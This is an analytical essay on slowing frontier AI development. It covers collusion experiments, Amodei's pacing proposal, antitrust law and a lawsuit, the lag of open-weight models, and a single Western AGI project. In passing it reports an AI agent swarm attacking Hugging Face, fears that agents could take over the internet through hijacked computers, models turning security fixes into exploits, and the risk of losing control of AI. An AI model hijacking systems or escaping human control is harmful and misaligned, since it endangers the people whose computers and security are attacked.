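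Economists have tested the effect of the number of competitors in experiments where volunteers run imaginary companies and earn real money. In *Two are few and four are many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler put participants into markets of two, three, four or five firms. In each round, every participant decided how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Participants faced the same rivals throughout and couldn't talk to them.

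The researchers looked for total output below the Nash equilibrium level as a sign of collusion. Suppose, for example, that the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. The firms earn most as a group if they produce 49.5 units in total. If each firm looks only to its own profit, total output at the Nash equilibrium is 66 with two firms, about 74 with three, 79 with four and 82.5 with five.

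Huck and colleagues found some collusion in markets with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce at about the equilibrium level. Firms in markets of four or five never colluded, and some of these markets produced far more than that. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (2018), by Niklas Horstmann, Jan Krämer and Daniel Schnurr, pooled earlier experiments and added two new ones. It also found less collusion with three firms than with two, and less with four than with three.

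These results concern people who have to guess what their rivals intend, but a pact among AI companies would be explicit. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann compared markets of two, four, six and eight price-setting firms, with and without the ability to exchange messages. Communication raised profits in markets of every size, most of all in medium-sized ones. Groups that had been allowed to communicate kept colluding after the researchers stopped the messages.

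If these experimental results carry over to AI, four or five frontier developers are probably few enough to slow down together only if they can talk to each other. The law on what competitors may say to each other would therefore be unusually important. The experiments are only a rough guide, because participants could see the results of each round and start again in the next, and nobody could win the whole market permanently.

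### What the companies agreed to in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that, within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He didn't propose a halt, but he thought that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

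His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. In the second step, which resembles a cartel, the companies would set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, this could mean shared checkpoints, where a model able to exploit software flaws on its own, for example, would need certain safety certificates before work on it continued. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI.

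The replies came within hours. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Altman also pledged to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and WKAR later named Microsoft's Satya Nadella as another supporter. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

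This fell far short of a pact. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the rivals endorsed "variations" of it. Four days after the essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that nobody had named a model that would be delayed as a result.

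Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said days after the essay that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that the talks seemed to be about cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown.

| Measure | Who took it up | Status |
|---|---|---|
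| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each company made its own pledge, and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators |
| Slower progress in general | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Endorsed, without a common plan |
| Talks on safety | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Under way in September |
| Joint limits on the pace of development | Amodei | Proposed, with rivals endorsing variations |
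| Later start for the next model's pre-training | Anthropic | Decided alone |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve its successors | Anthropic | Trial, decided alone |

The last two measures come from Amodei's second essay, of 30 November. Mynavi News reports that the postponed pre-training is now due to start in January 2027, and that Anthropic may delay it again if its security and safety work isn't ready. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. During the 14-day wait, Anthropic may still use the new model for safety and security research once it has confirmed the model is safe to use internally.

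Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained three frontier models a year, Anthropic's trial would keep new models out of capability research for a total of 42 days a year, and the legal requirement would do so for 180 to 270 days. The difference gives some idea of how much longer a company thinks it can wait when its rivals have to wait too.

Anthropic's restraint also had limits. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, both Anthropic and OpenAI went on releasing top models after September and said they meant to slow the work, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public. The theory would predict this from companies that want to go more slowly but can't rely on each other. They would take small steps that each can manage alone, which, by Gan's estimates, reduce the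 risk much less than the same steps taken by all.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output with no other purpose, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any harm or had good reasons. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms.

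The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a limit on output. If it did, even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't protect the companies. A court would look much less favorably on a promise to slow down together than on a joint safety research project in which each company sets its own timetable. But such a project wouldn't commit the companies to slowing down.

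In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs, and the Court answered that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition is bad. Unlike an agreement among AI companies to slow down, the ban directly raised the members' own fees. A court might be more sympathetic to companies that gave up sales, but to rule for them it would have to depart from the 1978 reasoning.

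The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers a limited antitrust exception. It reduces the damages companies face if they register a joint research project and then lose an antitrust lawsuit over it, and it requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the project. Holland & Knight describes such protections as only partial and therefore advises companies to involve the government.

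### The consumers' lawsuit

The four consumers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI filed their case in federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when the chief executives replied to Amodei. They say the coordination began with the July statement by the companies' employees.

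The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. They object to companies replacing individual responsibility with a collective decision. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the argument that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

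The suit seems weakest on whether the companies made an agreement at all. US courts don't treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of a conspiracy, and a public message that a rival "is right" doesn't commit anyone to anything. The July statement asked for government action, and antitrust law generally protects companies that lobby together for a law. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers lost something, which is harder while the companies keep releasing better models.

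Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage companies from making a real agreement. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, and a signed pact to slow down would give them evidence that social media posts don't. The companies therefore face more antitrust risk from doing what Amodei proposed than from anything they have done so far.

### Should the companies get an exemption?

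Amodei anticipated this problem. He wrote that the government could mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and that it would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But OpenAI's Altman wrote that the companies didn't have to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before beginning, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported, and his colleague Lehane said that the current safety talks didn't need a waiver.

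Both sides may be right, because they are discussing different kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably compare ways of testing models without an antitrust exemption. But according to Miller, Amodei wanted a waiver that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development, the kind of agreement antitrust law treats most harshly.

A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable, citing a single unnamed source, reports that lawmakers have folded it into the annual defence bill. The bill would help companies learn from each other's accidents, but an exemption for sharing information about threats wouldn't cover an agreement to slow down.

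Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a broader antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse". The American Conservative compares it with the National Recovery Administration, a 1930s New Deal agency that let industries write their own codes of competition. The president of General Electric had promoted similar plans for trade associations that would keep prices high.

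The American Conservative also suggests a financial motive for a pact. AI companies lose money because each must keep up with the others' spending on training. If they all slowed down at once, they could spend less without fear of being overtaken. This would make a pact attractive even to companies that didn't care about safety, so it matters what a proposed pact would limit. An agreement to buy fewer chips would save its members money, but embedded evaluators and stricter security would add to their expenses, so the charge of profiteering fits those measures less well.

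The same article also objects to evaluators. It says railway companies once lobbied for laws that made them publish their rates, because members cheated on their cartels with secret discounts, and that Amodei wants evaluators to inspect AI companies for a similar reason. The economic comparison is fair, since a pact works only if its members can catch cheating. But published rates kept customers from getting lower prices, while an evaluator who catches a company skipping a safety test also protects people outside the pact.

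### Companies that are left out

Cartels also fail because companies that never joined can sell more when members cut output. In AI, the outsiders include Cohere, the Institute of Foundation Models, the Chinese developers and, if Zuckerberg stays out, Meta. If the leaders went at half speed, a company six months behind that kept its full pace would catch up in a year, assuming it could advance as fast as the leaders did before they slowed down.

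Smaller companies complain of the opposite danger. Bellamy feared that an industry-wide freeze would keep his institute six months behind while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Frosst had the same worry about a private pact. But a pact that binds only its members leaves outsiders free to catch up, and may help them a great deal. It would harm smaller companies if the leaders could impose it on them, for example by getting cloud providers to require the same standards of every customer, or if it became the model for a law.

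Followers will therefore erode a pact that doesn't bind them, and the most cautious companies may lose their place to less cautious ones. Binding the followers would require powers that private companies don't have and that competition law exists to deny them. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Tom's Hardware, made a related objection, calling the plan a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

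### Would a rule for everyone do the same without a pact?

Amodei prefers a law. In the September essay, quoted in The American Conservative, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing" because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he proposed voluntary standards in parallel only because laws take time. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same rule aren't making an agreement with each other.

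A rule adds a penalty for cheating that doesn't depend on rivals. In the earlier example with five companies, suppose that a secret sprint has a 30 percent chance of winning the race for good. Cheating is then worth 37 and compliance 20, so the expected penalty has to be at least 17. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the fine must be 34, which is more than the whole company is worth unless it wins. No ordinary fine would be enough, so the authority would need the power to stop a training run before it finishes.

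Amodei's November principles include that power for models that fall short of the security and safety standards for their level of capability. Companies would also have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. Mynavi News reports that he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness even if they follow the rules.

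A law would require the same access to the laboratories as a pact would. David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors leaves out the serious government penalties that make those supervisors effective. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that companies have voluntarily given even the access they promised, because they also have intellectual property to hide. He adds that Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own use, so a company can comply on paper while basing its real decisions on different rules.

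The larger obstacle in 2026 was political. Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX", and his administration wanted neither a waiver nor a binding slowdown, though it sponsored the voluntary White House Accord. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats would control both the House and the Senate from January 2027. They could then pass a bill, but overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

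Until a law passes, any slowdown depends on what each company will do alone and what they can say to each other without risking another lawsuit. Because there are so few frontier developers, their leaders could respond to one essay in an afternoon, but the companies haven't yet agreed on a joint limit on how fast any of them may develop AI.

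## Can the number of frontier developers be kept small?

A licensing scheme that relies on having few frontier developers has to keep their number small. In September 2026 the economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that doing so would soon become very hard.

### Hanson's argument

Most supporters of AI regulation want to cover only a few companies for now, and some think a treaty between the United States and China would be enough. Hanson replies that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years (the plausible range is threefold to thirtyfold). So each year more countries, companies and other organisations can afford to build, buy or rent AI at any given level of capability. A regulator who wants to control AI at that level has to cover more of them every year, and Hanson sees no obvious limit to how many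 it will have to cover.

Hanson also expects the rules to spread to more technology. Inspectors might start with specialised chips and data centres, but other hardware would soon be good enough to make powerful AI. No clear line separates AI from other software, and regulators tend to expand what they regulate even when technology doesn't change. He fears that an agency would end up regulating most software and hardware.

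At his rate of a tenfold fall in costs each year, a model as capable as one that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million after one year, $10 million after two and $1 million after three. Thousands of companies can spend $1 million on a model, compared with the very few that can spend $1 billion.

### Does training get cheaper that fast?

Hanson's rate is for using AI, and training costs may fall at a different speed. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that training costs halve every eight months, or fall 2.8-fold a year. They also note that OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, while DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That is a twentyfold fall in about 21 months, or 5.5-fold a year.

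Critics object that DeepSeek's cost figure leaves out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now use DeepSeek's method without paying for the research again.

Estimates of how fast the cost of using AI is falling differ widely. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared two models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 four months later. At that rate, the cost would fall about fifteenfold in a year. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* found that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or only about twofold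 a year. The OECD index covers the whole market, so it can fall much more slowly than the lowest price for a fixed task.

| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Cost of the $1 billion model after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions, Hanson's lowest rate | 3-fold | $37 million |
| Answering hard questions, Hanson's main rate | 10-fold | $1 million |
| Answering hard questions, Hanson's highest rate | 30-fold | $37,000 |
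| Training, if costs halve every eight months | 2.8-fold | $44 million |
| Training, from GPT-4 to DeepSeek's V3 | 5.5-fold | $6 million |
| Using AI, by the OECD index | 2-fold | About $120 million |

The training estimates are near the bottom of Hanson's range. If costs halve every eight months, the $1 billion model would take nearly seven years to fall to $1 million, instead of three. After three years it would still cost about $44 million. That weakens his timetable more than his conclusion, since far more organisations can find $44 million than $1 billion. The eight-month estimate dates from 2024, before developers relied so heavily on training models by trial and error in virtual environments, and this newer kind of training may not get cheaper at the same rate.

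### Fixed and moving thresholds

Hanson's argument works best against a licence that applies to every model above a fixed level of capability. Such a licence suits dangers that remain after better models appear. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October 2026 report found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. GLM-5.3 was not the most capable model at the time, but that did not make people with unprotected browsers any safer.

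Hanson accepts that a threshold that moves with the leaders might make sense if only the strongest AI systems could escape human control and keep weaker ones in check. The threshold's scope could then stay small.

The more a licensing rule slows the leading developers, the sooner others come within its threshold and the regulator has more developers to inspect. Suppose the rule covers any developer within three months of the leader, and three followers are 6, 12 and 18 months behind. If they all advance at the same speed, only the leader ever needs a licence. If the leader slows to half speed and the followers don't slow down, each gap shrinks by half a month every month, and the followers need licences after 6, 18 and 30 months. If the leader stops completely, they need licences after 3, 9 and 15 months.

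This example assumes that the followers can keep up their speed without the leaders. Some of them probably learn from the leaders' models, so they would slow down too. If the threshold is fixed, slowing the leaders doesn't make followers reach it any sooner, but it doesn't prevent them from reaching it.

The American state laws set their threshold at a fixed amount of computing, 10²⁶ training operations, rather than a fixed capability. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, a developer that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today will need only 0.5 × 10²⁶ after 16 months. It could then build an equally dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability, and each cut would bring more developers under the laws.

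### How far behind are the followers?

Open-weight models are the followers whose lag is easiest to measure, because researchers know when each became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each open model's score on a general index, finds the first publicly available closed model that had reached it, and defines the lag as the time between the two releases. Epoch AI measures lag on its own general index, which combines many tests, and AISI compares models on hacking tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 by Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and a colleague, gives a newer figure using an index built to measure cyber capabilities.

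| Measure | Date | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | October 2025 | Average of the leaders | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general | May 2026 | Average of the leaders since January | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
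| Raschka, general | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |

The figures don't show a steady trend. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range, though the two tests differ. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps it had seen in April in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

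AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. The simulations also lack active defenders, so neither kind of test measures how well the models would attack a defended network.

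Two other tests found wide gaps. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which had replaced GLM-5.2 as the leading open model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American leaders on offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

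Public tests may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers can't train for, and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Raschka's index, Kimi's lag would be about six months instead of three. But private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting could make the models look worse than they are.

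A lag of three to seven months is short compared with the year or two of extra safety research that Amodei hoped a slowdown would provide. But a short lag doesn't mean every follower is a frontier developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on Raschka's index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368. Someone who downloads Kimi can use and alter a very capable model without being able to train the next one. The spread of capable models therefore threatens control over who can use a dangerous capability sooner than it threatens to increase the number of companies at the frontier.

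### Why the front may stay small

While older capabilities get cheaper, the newest models get more expensive. Goldstein and Salib also cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the computing cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months, the same time it takes the cost of a given capability to halve. At these rates, if the leading model costs $1 billion today, the leading model in two years would cost $8 billion, and a model as good as today's leader would cost $125 million.

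According to OECD figures, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, but the number offering the best performance available at some price rose only from two to eight over three years. The leading group includes newcomers as well as established technology companies, and a model usually keeps its place for only a few months.

The leaders also have an advantage in chips, data centres and electricity. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD expects the strong concentration of these inputs to remain a risk to competition. The OECD also lists AI systems that help to improve themselves as a possible source of a lasting lead. A company whose best model speeds up its own research could increase its lead over competitors that have only older models.

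Chip shortages already seem to be slowing Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. The article suggests that this, together with measures that make leading models harder to copy, could widen the Chinese lag to nine months. That figure is a forecast, and Raschka still measured Kimi's lag at about three months in December.

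### Is AI development a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two companies split that quantity into Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

If AI is a natural monopoly, meaning one company can serve the market at lower cost than several could, the number of frontier developers would fall without licensing. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think it may be, because a second company would have to pay the high cost of training again. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which could improve the model and attract more users.

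Goldstein and Salib disagree. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on training and $5 billion on answering users, and earned more than $10 billion. On those figures, one company could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion between them because both would pay for training. A monopoly would be cheaper by only a seventh, and customers might happily pay the difference for a choice of models.

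The result changes if training costs grow faster than sales. Suppose training rises to $20 billion and the cost of answering users stays at $5 billion. One company would then spend $25 billion, and two would spend $45 billion between them. Whether the leading group stays competitive depends on demand growing fast enough to pay for several training runs. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier companies still lose money, though they attribute this mainly to investment in research and growth.

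They make two further arguments against a natural monopoly. The first is that performance rises slowly with computing, and doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more. If it takes about 1,000 times as much, a developer can reach 90 percent of the leader's performance with about 35 percent of the computing, and 80 percent with 11 percent. Companies can therefore follow the leader at much lower cost. The second is that user data matters less than it used to, because models now improve largely by training on problems that developers build for them.

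Many of the studies that predicted concentration are old for this field. Goldstein and Salib list several, including papers from 2022 to 2024 by Narechania, by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, and by researchers at RAND, and argue that all of them came before DeepSeek showed how cheaply a company could follow. But one study on their list dates from October 2025, well after DeepSeek's V3. The OECD's 2026 brief, which does take these developments into account, finds lively competition between models but still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

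These positions conflict less than they seem, because a few companies can keep the lead while dozens follow a few months behind. In that case, high costs might be the main reason few developers meet a threshold that moves with the leaders, but they would do little to limit how many reach a fixed one.

### What it would take to keep the field small

A government that wanted to limit the number of developers above a fixed level would first have to control chips. The narrow supply chain makes this possible for now, but it gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given model halves every eight months, a run that takes 40,000 H100s today would take 5,000 after two years, too few for satellites to spot reliably. Controls also encourage the targeted country to build its own supply. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and rewriting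 its software for them. By the article's figures, Huawei's next chip performs only about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision operations per second as Nvidia's newest, so the move puts DeepSeek at a large disadvantage today but would leave it less exposed to American pressure later.

Developers can also rent chips, so cloud companies would have to check what their customers were training. The OECD says that three providers had 74 percent of the world cloud market in 2023, so a few companies could do most of the checking. But the largest cloud companies also develop or sell AI models, so they would be deciding whether their rivals could train models. Rental restrictions can also hurt other businesses. The new American ones have reportedly left data centres in Asia with spare capacity.

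Licensed developers would also have to protect their models' weights, because a thief who copies them gets the result of a $1 billion training run for almost nothing. Strict security slows research because fewer employees can work with the newest models, and a small developer has to pay for much of the same protection as a large one. Developers would also have to guard against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic strengthened its defences against this in October 2026. Developers also hide their models' reasoning from users, which makes that reasoning harder for outside researchers to study.

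None of this would work for long if developers could still publish their weights. AISI notes that once weights are public, developers can't monitor users, block them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its safeguards. Users don't need a large data centre either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A licence would therefore have to forbid open release above the dangerous level. The White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models doesn't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

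Limiting open release would take away real benefits. Users can run open models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Defenders also use open models, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents attacked it. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face hack* says that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody drawing up such a list can predict who will be attacked next. It concludes that most countries and companies may have to build their defences on open models. A critic quoted by The Next Web answers that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

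Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have already made it pointless to restrict leading ones such as Anthropic's Mythos. The tests by CAISI and AISI suggest that this is overstated, because open models lag by several months, which gives defenders time to use the strongest models first. But each restriction gives them only those months unless the developers who are behind face limits too.

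The United States couldn't impose those limits alone. On Raschka's index, the best American open model is almost three months further behind the leaders than the best Chinese one, so banning American open releases would hardly delay when anyone can download a given capability. China would have to agree to the ban, and its developers would have to give up the part of the market where they lead.

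## Does concentrating development add risks of its own?

A government that could keep the number of frontier developers small might go further and leave only one. In the race models, a lone developer is the most careful because it has nobody to beat. But rival developers help outsiders spot carelessness, and a rival state could respond to a merger that large.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They call development "centralised" when a single project does all the pre-training. A government could bring this about by merging the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. Licensing several companies would not count, even if the government decided who could start a training run.

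### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

They expected four effects from having one Western project instead of several:

- Western developers would race less, though perhaps not much less. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway.
- The race with China could slow down or speed up.
- Thieves would find it harder to steal the model's weights but would have more reason to try.
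- Power would be more concentrated.

Their best guess was that centralising is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power, but they held this view loosely and were more confident that the overall effect is unclear. They also thought that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

Hadshar and Davidson listed seven ways in which their guess could be wrong. The government might be able to protect one project from theft but not several. Regulation might fail to restrain separate companies. China might not speed up much in response. Someone might design reliable limits on a single project's power. Loss of control over AI, or the spread of catastrophic weapons, might be a bigger danger than concentrated power. A good single project might be easier to achieve than well-governed competition. Centralisation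 might be inevitable, although they doubted this because governments can also work through defence contracts and partnerships.

Whether a single project is worth its added risks depends largely on how likely someone thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10 percent. If a single project cut that risk by a fifth, the risk would fall by less than two percentage points, and a small rise in the chance of a dictatorship could cancel the benefit. For someone who started from 50 percent, the same cut would lower the risk by ten points, so they might reasonably favor a single project.

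Their guess also relied on regulation being a feasible way to limit racing between Western companies. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary accord and state laws on disclosure and audits, but no federal law on the pace of development. For now, this makes the alternative to a single project look worse than they hoped.

### What pooling the chips would do

Merging the developers would also merge their computing power. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest American project four to five times as much computing power, bringing the growth of training runs forward by about a year. If the government also spent as large a share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, they expected a gain of about two years. Such a project could train a model with 2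 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's total. They weren't recommending or predicting this project, and acknowledged that the preliminary experiments for such a large run would take time.

The gain from pooling looks somewhat smaller in newer figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The middle estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, about 3.5 times OpenAI's amount. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a 3.5-fold increase equals about 11 months of growth.

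About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went on running its products, so a project limited to these chips would have to stop serving customers to use all of them for research. But a government could also take chips from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide.

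Concentrating development could speed it up, leaving less time for safety research, new laws and a treaty. In the 2026 race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. The usual reply is that a project with a larger lead can slow down later, when the danger is greatest. If the United States is six months ahead of China and pooling adds 11 months to that lead, the project could pause for more than a year and still finish first.

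### How a rival state might respond

That calculation fails if China also pools its developers' chips. If China gains 11 months too, the American lead stays at six months, which gives the US no extra time for caution, and both countries reach dangerous capabilities almost a year earlier than they otherwise would.

China has far fewer chips, about 1.1 million by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, which is fewer than OpenAI alone used. But the time a country gains by pooling depends on how much bigger the merged project is than the country's largest developer. If five equal Chinese developers merged, they would have five times the computing power of each, worth about 14 months at the same growth rate. The lead would shrink to three months, even though China would still have much less computing power in total.

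Hadshar and Davidson give other reasons why the lead might not grow. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, however far ahead they were.

Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but this is much harder between states than within one. They worry that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse. A single national project would let these officials make that decision. Company executives also fear their rivals, but their government can tell them to stop.

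### One target or several

A single project might protect model weights from theft better, because it would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each and closer help from the intelligence agencies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that developers may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government help.

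The project's size limits this advantage. More staff and more buildings give spies more ways in, so a project much larger than the companies it replaced could be easier to penetrate. It would also be a more valuable target, and foreign states might attack it before its defences were ready.

The best numerical case for one project comes from a reader's comment on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the copy of the note on the forum LessWrong. Suppose hackers have a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project. If there are three projects, the hackers have to divide their efforts, and their chance against each falls to 33 percent. The chance that at least one project loses its weights is still:

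1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70

The commenter made these numbers up, but they show how much each smaller project would have to improve. The chance of theft from each of the three would have to fall to about 21 percent for their combined risk to match the single project's. Alternatively, heavier attacks on the single project could raise its risk from 50 to 70 percent, which would eliminate its advantage.

The calculation also assumes that breaking into one company doesn't make it easier to break into the next, and that all three models are worth the same. A flaw in software that the companies share would bring the total risk closer to 33 percent than to 70 percent. A thief who could break into only the least secure company might get an older or less capable model. On the other hand, some companies care less about security than others, and the commenter expects thieves to target those.

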